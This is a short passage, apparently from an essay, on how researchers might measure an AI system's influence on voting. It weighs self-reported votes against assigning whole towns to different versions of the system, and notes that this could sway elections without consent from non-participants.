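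Researchers would still have to rely on people's own reports of how they voted, because the ballot is secret. They could avoid this by assigning whole towns to different versions of the AI system and comparing official results, which would also capture opinions that spread from users to their neighbours. But that experiment could change who wins, and the users who agreed to take part couldn't consent for everyone else in the town.
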